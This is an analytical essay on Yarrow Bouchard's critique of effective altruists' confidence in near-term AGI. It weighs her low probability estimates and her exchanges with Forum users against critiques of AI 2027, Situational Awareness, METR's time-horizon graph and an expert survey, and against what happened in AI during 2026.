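# Yarrow Bouchard's critique of effective altruists' confidence in short AI timelines

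## Who Bouchard is and what she predicts

Yarrow Bouchard is a Canadian writer who has argued since April 2025 that effective altruists expect human-level AI far sooner than their evidence warrants. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It began around 2010 with a strong interest in finding the charities that most help the world's poor, and later took up risks to humanity's future, including AI. Members debate on the EA Forum, a website where readers' up and down votes on posts and comments add up to a score called karma. EA overlaps with the rationalist community, a movement around the website LessWrong and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rationalists have long warned of danger from AI.

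Much of the worry in both communities concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across intellectual work. People who think AGI is likely within a few years have "short timelines", which were not the standard view in EA as recently as 2022. David Mathers, a Forum user who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, made this point in a comment on Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), noting that William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, was still writing in 2022 that AGI might come within twenty years or might take more than fifty. ChatGPT came next, followed in late 2024 by OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, o1 and o3. These are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, trained mainly on text. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, says short timelines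 spread in the months that followed. By October 2025 Bouchard thought effective altruists commonly expected AGI in two to seven years.

Bouchard says she became interested in EA before it had that name, and before Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had a website. She later helped run a university EA group for a few years. The first post on her Medium blog, in 2015, was about the historic importance of AGI. She still thinks AGI is possible in principle and likely to come eventually if science keeps advancing, but she disagrees with effective altruists who are confident it will come soon.

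### Her definition and her odds

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), Bouchard defines AGI as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as humans do, and sets four conditions. The system must need no more examples than a human to learn something. It must be at least as reliable as people, so that if they get a task right 99.999% of the time, it does too. It must also adapt to new problems and produce new ideas at least as well as people do. She argues that only such a system could automate all human labour or take over the world.

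Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected in the comments that this definition is too demanding, since a machine could automate all labour while learning less efficiently than people. The objection matters because a demanding definition makes AGI less likely by stipulation, and a machine that doesn't meet it could still cause the job losses or loss of control that people worry about. Bouchard can answer this only from her view of the research, which is that an inefficient learner could never do all jobs because most jobs keep changing and leave too little data to learn from.

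She posted her first forecast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025), under the name Yarrow and gave no percentage in it. She began giving percentages in October and continued in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) and in later comments.

| Date of statement | Period | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2025 | by 1 January 2030 | no figure; AGI will neither exist nor be imminent |
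| 16 October 2025 | within 7 years | significantly less than 0.1% |
| 8 November 2025 | by the end of 2032 | significantly less than 0.1%, perhaps under 0.01% |
| 28 November 2025 | by the end of 2034 | significantly less than 0.02% |
| 7 December 2025 | next ten years | much less than 0.05% |
| 27 February 2026 | next ten years | much less than 0.01% |

Most of these rows cover different periods, and a longer period should have a higher figure. The last two are comparable, and between them the ceiling fell to a fifth of its former level in twelve weeks. Bouchard may not have changed her mind, since someone whose actual estimate is 0.001% could truthfully state both ceilings. But her published figure fell while models were improving. According to 80,000 Hours, early 2026 was also when many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI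 speeds up its own improvement.

### Her reasons

The core of Bouchard's case is a list of six research problems that she posted on 22 November 2025. She believes LLMs have made no progress on any of them.

- Hierarchical planning, or handling tasks that contain other tasks. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat.
- Continual learning. Current models learn during training and then stop, whereas people never stop.
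- Learning from video. Text comes in ready-made units of meaning, and a model can learn by predicting the next one. A single pixel means nothing, and the possible next frames are too many to predict pixel by pixel.
- Data efficiency, or learning from few examples.
- Generalization, or coping with situations unlike the training data. DeepMind's MuZero learned 57 Atari games but could not have played a 58th without training on it.
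- Reliability. Going from 90% correct to 99% and on to 99.9% takes exponentially more data at each step.

Her favourite illustration of data efficiency is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard assumes, very generously, that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That makes 23 years of practice, so the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. This ratio does not apply directly to LLMs. AlphaStar dates from 2019 and is not a language model, and LLMs can often pick up a small new task from a few examples in the prompt.

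She then argues that scaling, or improving models with more computing power and data but no new methods, cannot close the gap. She relies on Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of EA, who looked at reinforcement learning, the training of models by trial and reward. Ord estimated that using this method to make one more jump as large as those between successive GPT models would take a million times the total training compute of xAI's Grok 4. That would require five new data centres for each of the 200,000 chips in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity. Mathers replied that nobody has worked out how much computing power AGI needs, and that much recent progress has come from better algorithms. Ord's estimate shows that one way of improving models is becoming impractical. Bouchard's conclusion that AGI is impossible soon also depends on the claim that better algorithms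 will not arrive in time.

Her remaining evidence in 2025 was economic. She wrote that LLMs "can do almost nothing" when judged by their economic usefulness. She cited a study of customer-support workers in which AI help slightly lowered the quality of the best agents' work, and a trial by the research organisation METR in which programmers with an AI assistant were 19% slower.

### Whether the reasons support the number

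None of this produces a figure like 0.01%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) splits the event into necessary steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. Bouchard offers no such model, though one could be built from her six problems. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of being solved within ten years. If the six are independent, the chance of solving them all is 0.2 to the sixth power, or 0.0064%, which is below her 0.01% ceiling. But they are surely not independent. Data efficiency and generalization are closely related, and Bouchard herself connects the large amount of data AlphaStar needed with its trouble in hierarchical planning. If a single breakthrough would solve all six, the chance is 20%. The result therefore depends mostly on how correlated the problems are, which she doesn't specify.

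Her own caveats are also hard to reconcile with the figure of "less than 0.1%". In a footnote she says she does not claim to know that a solution to the video problem is extremely unlikely within seven years, only that nobody has any idea when it will come. In October she put her confidence in the figure at upwards of 95%. If her confidence is exactly 95%, there is a 5% chance that the figure is wrong. If the right probability in that case is the 2% or 3% that Mathers, himself a sceptic, gave to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, that case alone adds 0.1% to 0.15% to the overall probability, which is at or above her limit.

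When Mathers pressed her on this in November 2025, she answered that John F. Kennedy turning out to be alive was more likely than the rapid scenario. Mathers thought she asked good, tough questions but that this sort of certainty made them easy to ignore. Bouchard replied that she was simply reporting how unlikely the scenario seems to her, and that raising her numbers to be closer to other people's would be herding. She added that the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million doesn't matter for her purposes, since she wants to get on to the research problems, so her move from 0.1% to 0.01% should not be read as a measurement.

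### The exchange with Steven Byrnes

The best-received reply to her October post came from Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. His reply scored 71 karma, against 24 for the post itself. Byrnes does not believe that LLMs lead to AGI either, so he skipped most of the post. He disputed one sentence near the end, where Bouchard says that even if somebody soon discovered the approach that will replace LLMs, it would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to working AGI within seven years.

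Byrnes wrote that if someone had told you in 2018 that an obscure method, known from a paper or two, would within seven years absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, you would have called it extremely unlikely. Yet it happened. He thought this was a reason to start near fifty-fifty on whether a new approach needs more or less than seven years, and said he would not have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "less than 20%".

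Bouchard answered that if LLMs lead to AGI, seven years have already passed without it, and people who believe in that route expect another two to seven, which makes nine to fourteen in all. If LLMs don't lead to AGI, she argued, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, which she never doubted, but not that AGI can be reached in that time. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the history of LLMs as proof that AGI will arrive quickly. Byrnes had offered it only as a reason for doubt, and he asked where her own confidence came from. She conceded that it was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI".

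She then looked for better comparisons. Some forty years passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and AlexNet's breakthrough in image recognition. Yann LeCun, who published a research plan for human-level AI in 2022, guessed two years later that it would need at least another decade. Richard Sutton, who wrote a rival plan, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Byrnes pointed out that Sutton's guess hardly supports a forecast of under 0.1%, and that Wilbur Wright once expected powered flight to take fifty years and achieved it in two. He also thought she was measuring from too early a point, because an approach may sit in unread papers for decades and the relevant period runs from the last obscure paper to AGI.

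On a side issue, Byrnes had argued that today's computing power, software and expertise would help a new approach develop faster than LLMs did. The Forum user titotal doubted this, arguing that engineers have tuned most of these for the current approach and that a different one would run into its own bottlenecks. titotal compared Byrnes's view to expecting in 2020 that the work put into Google searches would make LLMs instantaneous. Byrnes replied that before deep learning took off, others had built general tools for handling large amounts of data and many machines, and that these tools did speed it up. Bouchard accepted this for general-purpose tools but doubted it for software specific to deep learning, so a new approach would have some head start of unknown size.

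Byrnes was right on the main point. When pressed on whether the successor to LLMs might already exist somewhere, Bouchard called the chance "basically unknowable", but her forecast depends on it. If the right idea may well be in print already, the total stays under 0.1% only if the chance of developing that idea within seven years is also close to 0.1% or lower. She said she had not really thought about a number for that chance. An honest figure on her premises would be a good deal larger and less precise, though nothing in the exchange shows that AGI is near.

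In December 2025 the Forum user AïdaLahlou welcomed Bouchard's call for outside scrutiny and for shifting some resources away from AI. On 18 February 2026 AïdaLahlou wrote under the same post that AGI no longer looked distant, because LLMs seemed to have acquired abstract reasoning through more computing power alone. The AI researcher François Chollet had earlier persuaded AïdaLahlou that this would take a new idea. AïdaLahlou's main evidence was that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored 5%. That result dated from December 2024, and by April 2025 Bouchard was already pointing to the harder ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored about 4%. In a reply of a few lines, Bouchard referred to the six problems and gave the figure of much less than 0.01%. A day later AïdaLahlou agreed that AGI was "still quite unlikely in the next decade" and stressed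 the misuse of existing systems instead.

### Her 2025 statements against the record of 2026

Nobody can score Bouchard's forecast yet because its deadlines are years away. But several of the claims it rests on were about what LLMs could do, and a year has been enough to test those claims.

In October 2025 Bouchard wrote, "I don't expect that performance on agentic tasks will rapidly improve." In agentic tasks, a model acts on its own over many steps, for instance by operating a computer. She reasoned that there were far fewer examples of such work to train on than the books and web pages from which models learned to write, and that pure trial and error had failed in games as complex as StarCraft. Her prediction soon proved wrong. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

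Bouchard was also wrong about AI's ability to make discoveries. In November 2025 she asked why LLMs had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field in the trillions of words they had generated, and she doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would yield the first. AI has contributed to new mathematics without any such increase. A December 2025 paper presented an inequality in algebraic geometry that was discovered and proved in collaboration with AI. AI systems have since helped solve problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, including numbers 205 and 1051 on a public list.

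In August 2026 the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) wrote that some uses of LLMs had only now become a net help to his understanding of mathematics, and that the net benefit was still small.

By the autumn of 2026, Bouchard had adjusted her description. She wrote in Forum comments that LLMs have become important in coding and certain forms of mathematical research, two fields that suit them unusually well, and that they may yet find a few more niches. She sees no sign of a general-purpose intelligence that makes all work more productive. This position is narrower than "almost nothing" and much easier to defend. A computer can check code and formal proofs, so a model can practise on them endlessly with reliable feedback, which most work doesn't allow.

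Attempts to measure messy work include simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks, and forecasters disagree about what the gap between their performance on clean and messy work means for AGI. These difficulties are some evidence for Bouchard's view, because running a shop takes the reliability and adaptability included in her definition.

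When Byrnes asked in October 2025 what would give her a sense of urgency, Bouchard answered that significant improvement in the areas where AI did poorly, including agentic work and original discovery, would be a reason to think AGI was closer. The figure she gave in February 2026 was her lowest yet, and by her own rule, progress in those two areas should raise it.

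## Whether the community's forecasts and graphs count as evidence

Bouchard admits that her own forecast comes from intuition. She objects that people who expect AGI soon also rely on intuition but present their forecasts as data, in graphs and models with dates attached. She has made this criticism of two long essays, a graph and a survey that effective altruists often cite. A forecast built on guesses can still come true, so these sources may have been accurate even if they are poorly supported.

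### AI 2027

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario AI 2027. In it, a fictional American company automates its own coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, by the end of that year.

A timelines model accompanied the story. One version starts from the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. Its other inputs are the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, the time each doubling of the horizon takes, and a judgment about whether doublings will get shorter. The forecasters gave a range for each input, and a computer drew many combinations to produce a spread of dates.

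For example, suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and must reach 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year. That takes eleven doublings, or 44 months at four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 27 months.

Bouchard says the model rests on its authors' intuitions. She is right about two of the inputs, because nobody has measured the horizon needed to replace programmers or knows whether doublings will keep getting shorter. A Forum post, *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, objects that putting invented numbers into a model produces invented results. The authors' later updates show how much the forecast depends on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At a steady four months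 per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written in August, says that forecasting from horizons has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to replacing programmers.

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model's mathematics, aimed mainly at the shrinking doubling times. In the example above, doublings that take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on never add up to more than 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting point then hardly matters. If AI could manage only one-second tasks today, it would reach 2,000 hours just nine months later than if it started from one hour. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be almost four years. titotal thought the authors had given far too little justification for a curve with such drastic effects.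 They had argued that somebody who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. That makes some acceleration plausible, but it gives no basis for estimating how much.

titotal also found that a curve the authors had shared publicly did not come from their model. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, and the team later built a new model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge the error in the graph. They calculate that METR's horizon for 80% success has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they showed.

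Their current forecast relies less on horizons. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

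This forecast is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did see that evidence, so its estimate deserves more weight than an outsider's intuition. But predicting a superhuman researcher next year from a doubling of speed today still requires a model, and the team's previous model had just failed badly.

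### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI was plausible by 2027. A well-known graph in the essay plots "effective compute" over time, with GPT-2 labelled as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler. Bouchard objects that nobody measures effective compute, and that other quantities in the essay's graphs are unlabelled or invented.

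The first objection goes too far. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with it counts as having used ten times as much as it did. Aschenbrenner expected each factor to grow about threefold a year, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year and 10,000-fold in four years. He didn't make up the efficiency figure, since he based both growth rates on published estimates by the research group Epoch AI, but it is rough because the saving depends on the task and the size of the model.

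Her objection is much stronger against the school ages. No test places GPT-4 at the level of a high schooler, since it passed exams that most adults would fail but got puzzles wrong that a child could solve. Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from "unhobbling", or removing limitations such as a model's inability to use a computer, and he conceded that these gains were hard to put on the same scale. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* makes the related complaint that Aschenbrenner's essay goes from high-school performance on some tasks to PhD performance on all of them. The curve for computing power cannot support that step, even if the curve is accurate.

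### The METR graph

Kokotajlo and colleagues still consider METR's graph the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. To make it, METR first has skilled programmers attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Since no existing test suited both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, METR combined three sets of tasks. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that one set contains 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, while experts get eight hours in the hardest set.

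AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1. It has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one. Its horizon for 80% success is therefore only half an hour. Finally METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where equal distances mean equal multiples. A straight line on such a graph means a constant doubling time, and on the recent trend that is about four months.

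On 5 October 2026 Bouchard attacked this work in *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*, which received 14 karma and eight comments. In Forum comments that autumn she wrote that METR had "made up a lot of the numbers for human performance", and doubted that the work would pass peer review at a good social science journal. One commenter apparently replied with a fact check by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Bouchard suggested asking Claude to refute its own fact check, but said it would be better to read a review by Nathan Witkin.

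Her charge fits the longer tasks much better than the whole set. METR's original 2025 paper used 169 tasks, of which 148 had measured human times and 21 had estimates. But in January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR disclosed that most of the longer tasks, which determine how the newest models score, had estimated times. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours that mattered in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could train for them, even by accident.

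The measured times also have problems. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), by a programmer who wrote one of the tasks, explains that testers could drop tasks that were going badly and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. Averaging only the successful attempts leaves out the slowest people and makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes AI look less capable. METR (2026) explains that it left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It adds that the best engineers would be faster than its testers, and that the tasks are tidier than real work and require little background knowledge.

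In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify how much people rely on it. Defenders point out that METR found similar trends in other fields. In a comment published by Transformer, which ran the article, Witkin replied that many of those trends also rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, and on equally unrealistic tasks. Witkin grants that the graph is enough reason to believe AI is getting better at software engineering, but thinks nobody still doubts that.

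If guesswork made every human time too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and correcting the error would lower the trend line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that shift would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

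An error that grew with task length would matter more, because it would change the slope. METR estimated most of the longer times, so Bouchard's objection is strongest here. The doubling time could also change if stronger programmers took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they had. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

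Even a perfectly measured trend would leave open whether the test measures what people say it measures, a problem called construct validity. Software tasks are a reasonable test of the claim that AI will soon automate programming, though they are tidier than real work. They are a poor test of AGI as Bouchard defines it, because they barely involve learning from few examples or coping with unfamiliar situations. METR has begun to test other abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add longer and more open-ended tasks and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people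 at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon keeps growing on work that a computer can check, but it is a mistake to infer the same growth on work that depends on judgement.

### The expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public about the future of AI. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

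On 14 November 2025 Bouchard criticised this question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. She thought even the slow scenario required so much progress that it would bias answers upwards. She also noticed that the experts had chosen the scenario that "best" matched their expectations, a qualification the reported result omitted. A few days later she added a third and most serious criticism, that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 instead of asking for a probability.

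Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 10% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The institute scored forecasts by squared error, which makes 26% the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the more likely case. The same belief can produce 20%, 26% or 10%, depending on the question and the scoring. Under the same assumptions, somebody who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress a 16% chance.

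Bouchard could not persuade the institute of this, so she "passed the baton," in her words, to titotal, who succeeded. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* credits her with finding the mistake. titotal doubts that many respondents worked out the best answer and thinks a good number gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. Mathers, one of them, admitted misreading the question. It is therefore not known exactly what the 23% means.

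The institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and corrected its Forum post too. It defended the question on the grounds that a forecast of the panel's future verdict can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on them. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the report, but pointed out that only a handful of the report's 18 questions concerned AI progress in general.

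The institute did not accept Bouchard's original complaint about the slow scenario. She had good reason to worry about wording. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds with examples. But she overestimated how ambitious the scenario was, at least for software. In the scenario, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely found new solutions to hard problems. By the end of 2026, AI had largely reached that level in programming and gone well beyond it in finding new solutions in mathematics. The scenario's household robots support her complaint better, because Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not expect reliable ones until mid-2032.

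### Postponed dates and scored forecasts

Bouchard also argues that believers in short timelines keep moving the date back. This was true of AI 2027's authors in 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began, but by early 2026 the median for automated coding alone, an earlier milestone, was late 2029. That median moved to mid-2028 in April, and in November the team settled on 2027 for a superhuman researcher. These dates are not exactly comparable because the milestones differ, but the forecasts moved later and then earlier. Metaculus's AGI forecast also slipped somewhat in 2025, after falling from about fifty years away in 2020 to less than ten by 2024.

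These movements weaken the claim that the date always recedes, but they support her other claim, that nobody is measuring it. A forecast that moves by more than a year within ten months depends heavily on the latest news and how the forecasters interpret it.

Her favourite failed prediction comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed, along with three of the other four forecasts it has settled. But the site tracks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to fail than ordinary ones. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei was much less wrong about the direction than about the date.

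In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that what AI company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Nearly everybody else had expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the public did worst. Most forecasters thought METR's 80% horizon would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although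 formal validation could take several years.

AI 2027 does well in this comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised that to 75%. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%, which makes AI 2027 one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, despite the faulty graph and the weakly supported curve. Bouchard was right to criticize much of the scenario's support, but has so far been wrong to expect its predictions to fail as a result. Someone who learns that an argument for AGI in 2027 is bad should return to the probability they would have given without it. That might be 2% or 20%, and the criticism itself is no reason to lower it to 0.1%.

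Todd's comparison also has limits. Todd already believed in short timelines before making it, and most of its forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue, which can rise quickly without AI becoming general. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

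## Deference, expert opinion and the influence of LessWrong

Bouchard thinks that the evidence for short timelines is weak, and that so many effective altruists accept it because they trust their own community more than outside experts. She says that most AI researchers disagree with them, that many effective altruists don't know this, and that LessWrong has lowered the community's standards of evidence.

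### What AI researchers think

Bouchard most often cites the finding that 76% of 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, from a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. She admits that she often shortens this to a claim about LLMs, although the question covered every current approach.

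The result counts against the view that AGI needs only more computing power, but it doesn't include a date. A researcher who is sure that scaling will fail may still expect a new method to succeed by 2032. The result doesn't include percentages either, which led to an argument in December 2025. The Forum user Mjreard said that "unlikely" is easily compatible with a 10% chance, especially since respondents could have picked "very unlikely". Mathers replied that people attach very different percentages to such words. Jason, another user, agreed that most of the field might see a 10% chance but said the survey doesn't establish that they do.

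Mathers and Jason are right about that, but the survey doesn't support tiny odds either. Suppose the 76% had a probability of 3% in mind, on average, and the other 24% had 40% in mind. The average across all the experts would then be about 12%, even though three quarters of them agreed with Bouchard.

An older survey is more useful here because it includes estimated dates. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task and when every occupation could be fully automated.

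| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | by 2027 | by 2047 |
| Every occupation automatable | by 2037 | by 2116 |

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second milestone should not come 69 years after the first. The gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view and that their answers depended largely on the wording of the questions. Readers can also choose which part of the forecast to stress. Bouchard put the two 50% dates in the title of a post in October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the 2047 date too, but adds that the researchers saw a 25% chance by the early 2030s.

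The survey is now three years old, and its 50% date for every task was 13 years earlier than the one in a similar 2022 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more recent, but the flaw Bouchard found makes its 23% hard to interpret, and it was asked about rapid progress by 2030, which falls short of AGI as she defines it. AI researchers have mostly underestimated progress since the 2023 survey, so that survey's dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

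### Whether she can cite them

Bouchard regards all AGI forecasts as guesses, including her own, and doesn't claim that the researchers are right. She cites the surveys to argue that people who already rely on others' guesses should at least look at a fair sample of them. The argument is sound, and anyone can make it, whatever their own forecast.

But in November 2025 she went further and wrote that her forecast looks much less like an outlier beside those of experts and superforecasters, whose median dates fall after 2045. One can infer little about the next ten years from a median, because two people can both name 2047 as their 50% date while one gives AGI a 10% chance by 2036 and the other gives it almost none. The researchers' more sceptical answer was 10% by 2037, about a thousand times Bouchard's ceiling of 0.01% for the ten years to February 2036. Somebody who says 60% gives six times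 the researchers' probability but is further from it in percentage points than Bouchard is, so which of them is the outlier depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

Bouchard's own advice on disagreeing with experts also applies to her. In *Disciplined iconoclasm*, Bouchard (2025) warns that people can defer to experts too much or too little, and she compares expert opinion to the stock market. Market prices are often wrong, but an investor who wants to beat the market must find the errors before others do and avoid making worse ones. By that standard, her forecast, which is a thousand times lower than the researchers', needs a reason they have overlooked, but the unsolved problems on her list are well known in the field.

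Mathers objected that if nobody can predict technology five years ahead, nobody should be very confident that AGI is far away. Bouchard answered that she had given a number only because nobody on the Forum would discuss the subject with her otherwise. Her forecast still expresses almost no uncertainty, even though she argues that AI timelines are uncertain.

### Trust within the movement

Deference means adopting a view because people one trusts hold it, without checking the argument. Everybody does this, since nobody has time to check everything. It goes wrong when people count the same opinion many times. If a hundred effective altruists took their date for AGI from one essay, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the essay contains.

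Bouchard thinks this is roughly what happened. She describes some members who know little about AGI and assume the community is probably right, and others who have never heard that most experts disagree. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts she began in 2023, she blames "EA exceptionalism", the belief that effective altruists are unusually wise and clever. People who believe this assume that someone would already have noticed any obvious error. She also suspects group polarization, the tendency of people to become more extreme after joining a like-minded group.

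Her evidence is mostly what she has seen on the Forum. The survey error fits her account, because the institute corrected it only after titotal, a better-known critic, took it up. She also accuses 80,000 Hours of implying, in a video about AI 2027, that experts agree with the scenario's main claims. Its written review fits her account less well, because there 80,000 Hours reports the researchers' later dates and explains why it also gives weight to people at the AI companies, who have been too optimistic but "among the most right about recent progress". Readers who defer to that review are therefore relying on a source that has examined the disagreement.

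### Comparisons with religion

Bouchard has also compared belief in imminent AGI to millennialism, the expectation that the world is about to end or be transformed. She asked how often such beliefs have been correct and suggested 0.00%. This statistic is skewed because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of the end of the world. It also depends on comparing AGI with prophecies, which have a much worse record than technologies on which the world's largest companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

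She developed the comparison in January 2026, in a discussion of deference. The philosopher Richard Chappell had argued in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. The Forum user fergusq objected that people should judge arguments rather than the standing of whoever makes them. Mathers replied that people may misjudge an argument, so they should let the opinions of credible people change their estimates at least a little.

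Bouchard accepted this for climate science, where at least 97% of the experts agree, but not for UFOs, which many intelligent people have also spent years studying. She argued that climate scientists, unlike UFO researchers, are an expert community with reliable ways of producing knowledge. She then pointed out that about 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI, and asked whether everyone must therefore give its account of the universe more than a 1% chance.

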